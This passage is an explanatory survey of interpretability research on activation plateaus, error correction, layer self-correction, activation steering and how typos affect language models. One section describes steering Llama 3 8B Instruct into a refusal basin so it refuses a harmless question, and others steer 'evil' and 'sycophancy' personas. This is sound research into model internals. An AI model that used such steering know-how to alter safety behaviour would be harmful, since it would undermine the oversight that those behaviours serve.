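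Plateaus develop during training. Janiak and colleagues repeated their interpolation with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, on five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. With random weights, the curves were nearly straight. They grew steeper in the middle as training went on and were steeper in larger models, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-weight OLMo model than in the 7-billion-weight one.

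They also mapped flat slices through the activation space of the 7-billion-parameter model, each passing through three real activations. The colour of each point showed which of the three activations' outputs the model's output resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, solid patches appeared, their edges grew sharper, and some patches seemed to split.

These patches are far larger than the flat-sided regions in the theorem about ReLU networks. Janiak and colleagues found that on a path between two prompts, the output typically crossed a single boundary while hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers in the last feedforward block changed sign. Each sign change is roughly a crease in the function the network computes, so most creases make little difference to the output. The team saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma,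 though later work with a different method found plateaus in a newer Gemma model.

### Where the plateaus come from

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show that plateaus form gradually across layers. When researchers mixed two activations early in the model and measured the relative distance after each later layer, every layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch between them sharper. The number of layers between the mixing and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

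Weak effects can compound across layers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each layer turned a relative distance d into 3d² − 2d³, which pulls any value below 0.5 towards 0 and any value above 0.5 towards 1. A point that started at 0.3 would be at 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.005 after four. One that started at 0.45 would still be at 0.26 after four layers, and one at exactly 0.5 would never move. Stacking such layers turns the gentle curve of a single layer into two plateaus with a narrow boundary between them.

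To find out which part of a layer causes the plateaus, the researchers froze one kind of block at a time by setting its output to its average over the whole path. Any remaining variation had to come from the other parts. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect on the curves, but freezing the feedforward blocks eliminated the plateaus.

Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because the softmax inside an attention head gives a token almost no weight when its score is far below the others and almost all the weight when its score is far above them, with a quick transition in between. The experiment may understate the role of attention, since only the last position varied while the earlier positions it attends to stayed the same.

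Normalisation is not necessary for plateaus. Researchers repeated the interpolation on a version of GPT-2 Large that had been fine-tuned to replace LayerNorm with a linear operation, and got almost identical curves. However, that model was originally trained with LayerNorm, so its plateaus could be left over from a mechanism that involved normalisation. Normalisation limits the effect of a very long vector, but it doesn't seem to explain the flat response to one of moderate length.

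Within the feedforward blocks, plateaus correspond to areas of low sensitivity. The *Jacobian* measures this sensitivity as a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. Its overall size rose sharply at the boundary between plateaus, where more of the blocks' intermediate numbers also changed sign per unit of distance. These experiments used a single model and mostly one kind of prompt pair, so the mechanism may differ in other models or on other prompts.

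Small disturbances still have an effect within a plateau, but it is much smaller than the effect at the jump beside it. Jaca and colleagues followed very small disturbances through a whole model and found that they grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. The size at a later layer was almost exactly proportional to the initial size (with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means proportional). So within the range they tested, there was no threshold below which a disturbance vanished.

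Later layers also compress disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of three large models and found that the layers together concentrate disturbances in a small fraction of the available dimensions. This compression too came from training, not from the architecture.

Even a disturbance that fades can leave information behind. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept vector to the activations of one sentence out of ten in Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When they added it beyond layer 8, accuracy fell to chance. They attribute this to attention heads needing enough later layers to pass on the signal before the residual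 stream recovers. A plateau in one prediction therefore does not prove that the model has lost all trace of the disturbance, since a different question may still reveal it.

### Why a crowded space would need correction

One theory of why models develop plateaus starts from the idea that a model represents concepts, or *features*, as directions in its activation space. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, models store many more than d features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This works as long as few features are active at once.

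Features interfere with each other because their directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive feature partly cancel but still add up to about 0.16 (√100 × 0.016). A later layer that reads the inactive feature would therefore receive a weak false signal. If each layer tripled this error, it would exceed the strength of an active feature after two layers.

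*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute logical operations on features that are either on or off. Its basic construction works for one layer, but the error can grow exponentially over many layers. To solve this, the paper adds an error-correction layer after each layer of computation, which keeps the same overlapping features but greatly reduces the interference between them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with d units per layer can then compute on about d^1.5 features at a time, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096.

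Such a correction can work roughly like a threshold. A unit that stays at zero until its input passes 0.5 removes a false signal of 0.16 but lets a real signal of 1 through. The same threshold would also block most random disturbances. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, a random disturbance of length 10 adds only about 0.36 (10/√768) to the reading of any one feature. A disturbance of the same length along a single feature's direction adds the full 10 to that feature's reading.

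This theory predicts plateaus around real activations, where most features are off and well below the threshold. A random starting point may have many features partly on and close to their thresholds, so a small push could immediately change some of them. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only "weak evidence" for error correction. Their proof shows that a network can correct errors in this way, but not that training produces such a network. It also assumes that features are either on or off, and it covers networks without attention.

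### Testing for privileged directions

A more specific prediction is that the model should respond sooner to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large one spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing single-feature directions with mixtures of them, which avoids having to find a fair random direction for comparison.

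They started from the last activation of a five-token prompt at an early layer and rotated it by an angle α without changing its norm:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · u

Here a is the original activation and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The response is how far this moved the activation at the second-to-last layer, taken as the median over 30 prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a set level. For each pair of directions, this level is half the largest response that both directions could reach on their own.

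Next they rotated the activation towards mixtures of two directions in varying proportions. Let s₁ be the amount of the first direction present when the plateau breaks, divided by the amount that breaks it alone, and define s₂ in the same way for the second direction. The researchers fitted the equation

s₁^p + s₂^p = 1

to the measurements. Its graph is a *superellipse*. With p = 2 it is a circle, and as p increases it bulges towards the corners of a square.

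The exponent p shows whether the two pure directions are special. With p = 2, the boundary is a circle in these units, so any other two perpendicular directions would describe it equally well. An even mixture breaks the plateau at the same overall size as either direction alone. If each direction had its own independent threshold, p would be very large, and an even mixture would have to be 41 per cent larger than a pure disturbance to break the plateau, since each part would have to reach its threshold by itself.

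A value of p = 2 rules out the kind of correction that superposition needs. The response then depends on a quadratic formula, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, so it can't respond to a much larger number of features without also responding to their mixtures. The model may still be more sensitive to one direction than the other when p = 2, because the scaling removes that difference.

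Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features. The concept directions were ordinary steering vectors, made from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts such as gender and wealth, for natural languages and for programming languages, and used the 318 pairs with little overlap. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, and the third from a sparse autoencoder. The other three kinds were controls. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

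| Kind of direction | Median p | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The differences between random prompts are the strictest control. Like the concept directions, they come from real activations, but the prompts in each pair share no concept. Their exponent is about 2, so the result for concepts is unlikely to come only from the general statistics of activations, a possibility that weakened the 2024 comparison.

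As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for concepts also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the response measure, the breaking level and the source of the text. The median p was between 2.11 and 2.50 in every case.

The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, a disturbance split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5 per cent larger than one along a single direction to leave the plateau. If 30 degrees is enough along either direction alone, the even mixture needs about 31.5 degrees.

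The true effect could be larger if the concept directions only approximate the model's real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a two-layer network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. They knew this network's exact features, so they could measure the exponent p for them directly, and it was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features (1 would be an exact match), p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. A language model's true features might therefore have an exponent well above 2.3, although this small network is very different from a transformer.

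A high exponent p does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### A simpler explanation

Plateaus might arise without superposition if a model performs well on natural text, encodes information along particular directions and reads it from them. Many slightly different inputs require the same prediction. For example, a multiple-choice question has the same answer whichever worked examples come before it, so the model can be right every time only if the resulting small differences in its activations have little effect. Performing well on natural text doesn't require this consistency around activations unlike any that text produces.

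A random disturbance barely changes an activation's component along any one direction the model uses, whereas a disturbance along that direction changes the component by the disturbance's full size. This also explains why the model is more sensitive to disturbances in certain directions.

This account explains why training would favour plateaus, but not how the model produces them. The experiments on GPT-2 Large partly answer this, suggesting that the feedforward blocks are responsible. The account also does not predict the exponents by itself. If the later layers responded linearly to their input, the squared size of the response would be quadratic in the disturbance, and p would be 2. A value above 2 requires the layers to treat individual directions non-linearly, for example by applying a threshold to each. But a model with thresholds and no superposition could also produce a value above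 2.

If plateaus exist to suppress interference, p should rise when a model has to store more features in the same number of dimensions, whereas this crowding should make no particular difference if correct behaviour and linear features are the whole explanation. In the two-layer network, p was highest with 16 times as many features as neurons, which fits the interference account. Researchers could check for the same effect in language models by training several that differ only in width.

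Another test would be to count the privileged directions. If there were more of them than the space has dimensions, that would be hard to explain without superposition, but 33 concept directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are far too few to show this. It would also help to check whether plateaus surround the activations of natural prompts that the model gets wrong. Error correction should work there too if only a few features are active, but the argument from correct behaviour gives no direct reason to expect plateaus around those activations.

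Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention the possibility that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold and that the layers return slightly displaced points to it. This explanation does not require a fixed set of feature directions. The attracting basins that Finlayson and colleagues propose would have a similar effect.

### Layers that undo the previous layer's output

There is also direct evidence that layers routinely remove part of what earlier layers add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between one layer's contribution and the next layer's averaged about −0.2.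 At that similarity, if the two contributions have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first.

This is far from what chance would produce, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries rarely have a similarity above 0.03 or below -0.03. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

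To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down before passing it on. When they doubled it, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the second layer often partly compensated by adding something in the same direction.

The Jacobian also shows which directions a layer cancels. If a small disturbance Δ enters a layer and the layer responds by adding λΔ, the stream afterwards contains (1 + λ)Δ. The disturbance disappears if λ = −1 and grows by half if λ = 0.5. For the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layers removed some components almost entirely and amplified others. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 values were negative, so the layers damp many directions to some degree.

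The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the ones that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one. They did not test this idea directly, but it fits the finding that the corrections became more frequent later in a text, where the model has more context.

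The same process could cancel an artificial disturbance that resembles a layer's normal output. But it can't be the general cause of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues found it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 or Phi, both of which have plateaus. The process and the plateaus may still share some mechanisms, since feedforward blocks produce most of the effect in both cases.

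The correction also has a limit. When the researchers amplified a layer's contribution to more than twice its normal size, the next layer's correction began to weaken. They suggest this may be why steering often has no effect until the push is very strong.

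## When large disturbances change the meaning and when they destroy coherence

A disturbance large enough to push an activation off its plateau may leave the model writing fluently about something else, or it may make the text incoherent. Finlayson and colleagues offer a detailed explanation of why models so often stay fluent, and research on steering shows when they stop being fluent.

### The funnelling hypothesis

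Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a language model's layers passively constrain its activations, moving almost any activation towards *attracting basins*, which are regions that lead to coherent text. Similarly, a dead trout can swim upstream in turbulent water because of the mechanics of its body, without using its muscles.

To look for basins, they rotated an activation in a full circle around the origin, using the same norm-preserving rotation as in the tests for privileged directions. Moving in a straight line would soon produce activations with norms so large that the layers just add a nearly constant vector to them, which reveals little.

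The researchers ran the points on the circle through one or more layers and measured two things. *Norm growth* is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. *Speed* is how far the output moves for each small step around the circle. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low, as expected inside a basin, and pull them apart where it is high.

Many of these experiments removed the rest of the prompt except for the beginning-of-text marker, which isolated the effect of the feedforward blocks. The patterns of norm growth were similar with the context left in place.

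### Real activations and imitations

If layers treat natural activations specially, they should respond differently to imitations. Finlayson and colleagues made three kinds of imitation for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. *Norm-matched* activations have a realistic length but a random direction. *Shuffled* activations take each entry from a different natural activation, so every entry is realistic but the combination is not. *Gaussian* activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so they reproduce the correlations between pairs of entries.

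Natural activations lay in a valley where norm growth was modest, with much higher growth on both sides. Many also lay on a small bump inside the valley. Norm-matched activations fell outside the valley, while shuffled and Gaussian ones fell inside it but mostly not on the bump.

This difference was enough to tell natural activations from imitations with a single threshold on norm growth. The researchers scored the threshold by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random natural activation and a random imitation in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian activations, the hardest to detect, the result depended heavily on the layer:

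| Model | Best layer | Median layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.618 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.478 |

The best scores are inflated because they come from picking the best of 13 to 15 layers. But even the median scores show that the layers respond to structure in natural activations beyond their mean and covariance. A Gaussian measure of distance would not detect this structure, since it would score the imitations as typical.

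At many layers, the shuffled and Gaussian activations shrank, whereas natural ones generally grow from layer to layer. Shrinking is unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose a layer adds an update 0.4 times as long as the activation. The activation shrinks only if the cosine similarity between the two is below −0.2, which is far outside the usual range for random vectors with this many dimensions. The update must therefore depend on the activation and point partly against it.

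After more layers, the imitations' norms grew at a rate closer to that of natural activations. The norm-matched imitations grew very fast at first, then hardly at all, before settling near the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers move imitations into more natural regions. The evidence is indirect because an activation could grow at the natural rate without resembling any that text produces. The experiment also does not show whether the model would write coherent text from such an activation.

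### Barriers between natural activations

For a single layer, the speed around an imitation looked much like the speed around a natural activation. They differed when the researchers drew the circle through two activations and ran it through several layers. The speed peaked between two natural activations, and the researchers call this peak a barrier. Pairs of shuffled or Gaussian activations mostly had no barrier and seemed to share one basin. Barrier height separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of imitation.

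Older results on GPT-2 small from Giglemiani and colleagues help to interpret this. They built imitation activations from the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In the simpler version, they replaced each direction active in a real activation with another that is about equally rare. In the better version, they also reproduced the angles between the most active direction and the others. When they pushed real activations towards the better imitations, the output jumped after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for real targets and 52 for Gaussian ones. But the plateaus around the imitations were weaker than those around real activations.

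This may be compatible with the funnelling hypothesis, although it seems to conflict with it because an activation being drawn into a basin ought to resist small pushes. A ball on a ridge will roll into a valley, but a small push decides which one. An imitation might likewise end up in a natural region, with small differences in where it starts affecting which region it reaches. The missing barriers are also consistent with this explanation, because without a barrier the output can change gradually from one result to another. The two teams used different models and made their imitations differently, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their results. If it is right, a model could write coherently from an unnatural activation, but the subject would be hard to predict.

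### Steering from one basin to another

If each natural activation sits in a basin, steering should change a model's behaviour by carrying activations across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues first tested this on refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a steering vector made from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, many activations had two basins, one holding the activations from compliant replies and the other holding those from refusals.

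They then asked "Why is the sky blue?" and moved the activations into the refusal basin at only the first position of the reply. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later positions tended to fall into the refusal basin without further steering. The output was coherent but no longer fit the question. Researchers usually apply a weaker push at every position, but here a single stronger push was enough. This was an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often the method works.

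The language experiment was larger. The researchers averaged layer-16 activations from English, Greek and Chinese Wikipedia and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. A map of the space along these vectors showed one basin per language, with English taking up the most room. They predicted that steering from English to Chinese fails when the push stops short of the Chinese basin or overshoots it, so they chose the strength separately for each token to land at the point of lowest speed. They tested this on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages:

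| How they chose the strength | Chinese next token, Wikipedia | Chinese next token, web | Non-Chinese next token, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese next token, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Landing in the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trying them | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

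The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Aiming for the basin beat the tuned strength by only one point on Wikipedia, where the tuning data came from, and by three points on other web pages. This is decent evidence that the basins affect what the model does. But the test checked only the next token's script, so it does not show that the Chinese text made sense.

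### How steering destroys coherence

Steering greatly reduces coherence in experiments that score whole responses. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from writing in capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when they described the behaviour in the prompt instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

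These averages depend heavily on the steering strengths the researchers tried, because coherence fell steadily as the strength increased and approached zero at the top of the range. The target behaviour first became stronger and then weaker, so past some point, increasing the strength further reduced both the behaviour and coherence.

How well steering worked also depended on the kind of behaviour. It was about as good as prompting at making a model express personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse at making it imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply the facts it needs to play a particular person.

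In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for six personas, including "evil", "sycophancy" and "humorous". Coherence collapsed at lower strengths and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Adding a vector and subtracting it move an activation equally far, so distance cannot explain the difference. Suppression moves the model towards neutral replies, which are much closer to what it normally writes.

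Standard tests mostly failed to detect the loss of coherence. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, changed by less than 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. A model can therefore still choose correct answers when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably either. Scores on an instruction-following test fell, but only after coherence had fallen.

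The judge's definition of coherence was broader than the one used so far here. It also counted hallucinations and confusion against an answer, so a fluent answer full of invented facts would lose points. Part of the measured drop in coherence, especially for the hallucination persona, may therefore be a drop in accuracy.

### A formula for the decline

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to describe these curves with a formula based on an activation manifold. They assumed that the later layers can reliably process activations near the manifold, and that this *validity* declines with distance from it. For a push of strength m in the positive direction, they modelled validity as

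D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the push meets the manifold again, L controls how far validity extends, and p controls how quickly it falls. With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.1 at strength 6. A push in the negative direction has its own three constants.

They then separated two effects of steering. *Preference* is how much the language model favours an answer that shows the concept over a matched answer that shows its opposite. *Utility* is its ability to give a valid answer of either kind. In their mathematical model, the log-odds of utility follow D(m) alone, while the log-odds of preference follow (αm + β)·D(m), where α measures how well the push lines up with the concept. In the example above, the steering term m·D(m) is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 at strengths 1, 2 and 6, so the concept gets stronger and then weaker.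 This resembles the pattern Bas and Novak found.

The formula fitted measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be a perfect fit), and it fitted changes to a model's weights about as well as it fitted steering. But this is weak evidence that leaving the manifold causes the decline, because Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to a manifold. They assumed that this distance grows with the push and chose the constants to fit the results. The utility curve has eight adjustable constants, six for validity and two for its scale and offset, so it can fit almost any smooth curve with a single peak.

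Their measure of utility is also an imperfect measure of coherence, because they estimated it from the total probability of the two matched answers, one for the concept and one against it. If steering shifted probability to a third answer that was equally fluent, utility would fall.

### Moving steered activations back

Steering could also wreck a text in a way that does not depend on a manifold. If part of the steering vector reaches the output layer, it raises the scores of the same words at every step, whatever the context. Suppose the word "science" normally scores between 4 and 12 points below the best candidate. A boost of 3 would never make it the top choice, a boost of 8 would often do so, and a boost of 13 would do so every time, leaving the model stuck on that word.

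Testing whether unnatural activations are the cause would require making steered activations more natural without weakening the concept. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from examples, on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models. Such a network can produce new samples that resemble its training data by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps.

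To correct a steered activation, the method puts its entries on a common scale, mixes it half and half with random noise, and has the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides small details, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of natural activations. A large change survives better because it is still much bigger than the noise. If steering has moved an activation 8 standard deviations in some direction, the mixture still contains a shift of 4, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

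The procedure does little damage to activations from ordinary text. When Luo and colleagues applied it to them, the prediction loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they reconstructed the activations with a sparse autoencoder.

In tests on 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder directions, three persona vectors and vectors for positive sentiment, the correction improved fluency at the same strength of concept. In one example, a model steered towards scientific testing methods got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for". With the correction, it wrote a grammatical sentence about following an official association's testing methods.

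The comparison holds the strength of the concept fixed, so the correction cannot work only by undoing the steering. Diffusion models trained with more computing power were better both at capturing natural activations and at correcting steering. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. These results support the idea that unnatural activations cause part of the loss.

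Off-manifold activations do not seem to cause all of the loss of coherence. Even when a diffusion model corrected the activations, stronger steering made the text less fluent. In one comparison for the "evil" persona, the correction allowed a strength of 3.0 instead of 2.0 at the same fluency score, but that score was only 34 out of 100. The diffusion model corrects each position separately, so it can produce an activation that would be natural in some text but is wrong for the sentence the language model is writing. It also would not prevent the same concept from dominating at every step.

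### Straight and curved paths

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, so if natural activations lie along a curve, steering from one to another passes through regions where natural activations don't occur. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compared straight and curved paths between the same endpoints, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

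In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations in Llama 3.1 8B for each possible answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve was a loop with the days in order. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve between two answers, or along the straight line between them, and recorded the probability of each answer. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

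The researchers also fitted a curve to the answer probabilities that the model gives without intervention. Their measure of unnaturalness adds up how far the probabilities stray from that curve over the whole path:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight paths were 2.8 times as unnatural as the curved ones. A curved path can disturb the activation more and still give more natural results. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two opposite points is 1 unit from the start and 1 unit from the circle. The midpoint of the curved path is about 1.41 units from the start but still on the circle.

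Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the curve much more closely than a straight line does. For the months of the year, the curve accounted for 75 per cent of their variation by the researchers' measure, compared with 32 per cent for points on the straight path.

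In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, which it learned to continue with roughly the right average and spread. They then tried to move the average of its predictions from 300 towards 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Steering the activations in a straight line reached the new average but made the spread much too wide, while steering along the curve of natural activations kept the spread close to 100.

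These experiments show that leaving the natural curve in activation space distorts a model's predictions, but they measured only the next token. Most of the distortions would not make a text incoherent. A jump from Tuesday to Friday changes the meaning, and predictions spread over a wide range of numbers are still valid numbers. Only the unrelated tokens near the middle of the line look like the start of incoherence.

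Curves are also much easier to find for days or numbers, which have an obvious order, than for "evil" or "humorous". *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared straight and curved steering on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature. It reports that straight steering degraded badly on strongly curved surfaces while curved steering stayed stable, but this test did not measure how curved a real model's activations are. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) acknowledges that the usual conditions for estimating a manifold from samples are "unverified and likely violated" for language models. For example, the theory requires independent samples, but the activations within a text depend on one another.

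### Size, direction or distance from natural activations

Size is the easiest of the three to measure, and stronger steering in a single direction does eventually destroy coherence. *Creative Collision* (2026) reports that a blend of steering vectors for two directors' styles gave lower perplexity than either vector alone, and attributes this to the blend being shorter. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.29, so their average is only 80 per cent as long as either one. But the blend also points in a new direction, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

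The size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its effect when comparing disturbances in different directions. Adding a persona vector does more harm than subtracting the same vector, and a random rotation of up to about 40 degrees barely changed GPT-2's predictions.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) rotated activations in seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights until the cosine similarity with a concept direction reached a chosen value. They then varied the norm without changing the angle. At a similarity of 0.7, multiplying the norm by 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed how strongly the model expressed the concept.

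They got a similar benefit by adding enough of the concept vector to reach the same angle, without rescaling the activation afterward. The table below shows what each method does to an activation of length 1 that starts at right angles to the concept vector.

| Method | Final length | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate and keep the norm | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Rotate and lengthen by 20% | 1.20 | 0.85 |
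| Add the concept vector | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The rotation that keeps the norm moves the activation the least, yet it did more harm than either alternative. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information besides the concept. But normalisation gives the next block the same input in all three cases, which does not fit well with this explanation. The cases do differ in the relative size of the updates that later blocks add. If a distorted activation leads to harmful updates, a longer activation would dilute them, which might explain why the alternatives did less harm.

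However, restoring the original norm made little difference when the researchers added the same amount of the concept vector at every position. It mattered when they forced every position to the same angle, which requires much larger changes at some positions than at others. Their perplexity figures measure how well the steered models predicted Wikipedia passages, which a model can do badly while still writing fluently.

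The direction of a disturbance seems to matter more than its size. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads in a single layer were responsible for much of a persona. Steering only the outputs of those heads produced the persona with less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream. They think the usual vectors contain irrelevant components that get amplified along with the persona. Bas and Novak likewise found that vectors made from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text broke down, probably because averaging removes noise from the direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the examples point in similar directions, though this predicts whether steering succeeds, not when the text collapses.

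Distance from natural activations explains more of the results than the size of the disturbance does. It explains why curved paths and the diffusion model help, and it could explain why amplifying a persona is worse than suppressing it. It can't explain everything, because the random rotations in GPT-2 probably also led away from natural activations and had little effect. The best predictor may be distance along the directions that later layers respond to.

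*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Gaussian measure to calculate an activation's distance from natural ones, and treats the activation as out-of-distribution if it is farther out than 95 per cent of them. To compare the predictors fairly, researchers could apply pushes of equal size in many directions, measure how far each push moves the activation from natural ones, and score the resulting text.

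Such a test would also have to control for the number of positions steered. The single strong push into the refusal basin left the text coherent, whereas the persona experiments applied the push at every token of the response. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the repetition rather than from how far any one activation moved.

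## Typos, shuffled words and noise

Misspelling a word changes a model's input without requiring access to its weights. Typing "expkains" instead of "explains" gives the model an unusual sequence of normal embeddings, which may still produce unusual activations.

He and colleagues tested a 2019 model that already wrote fairly good continuations of shuffled text, so the bigger worry is a fluent answer that does not fit the question. In an example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a few mistyped words in a maths problem changed a model's answer from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem. Most experiments on damaged text also grade answers for correctness, so they measure fidelity and provide little evidence about coherence.

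### Typos in exam questions

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. They put at most one typo in each word and left numerals unchanged. They also tested two of the models on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training.

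| Model | MMLU, no typos | MMLU, typos in 5% of words | MMLU-CF, no typos | MMLU-CF, typos in 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 65.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost 5 points even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

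The first few typos caused about half of the drop in GPT-4o mini's MMLU score. The score fell about 7 points when 5 per cent of words had typos, and only about 6 more, to 68.8 per cent, when 75 per cent did. In a 40-word question, those rates mean 2 typos and 30 typos.

### Why the first few typos cost so much

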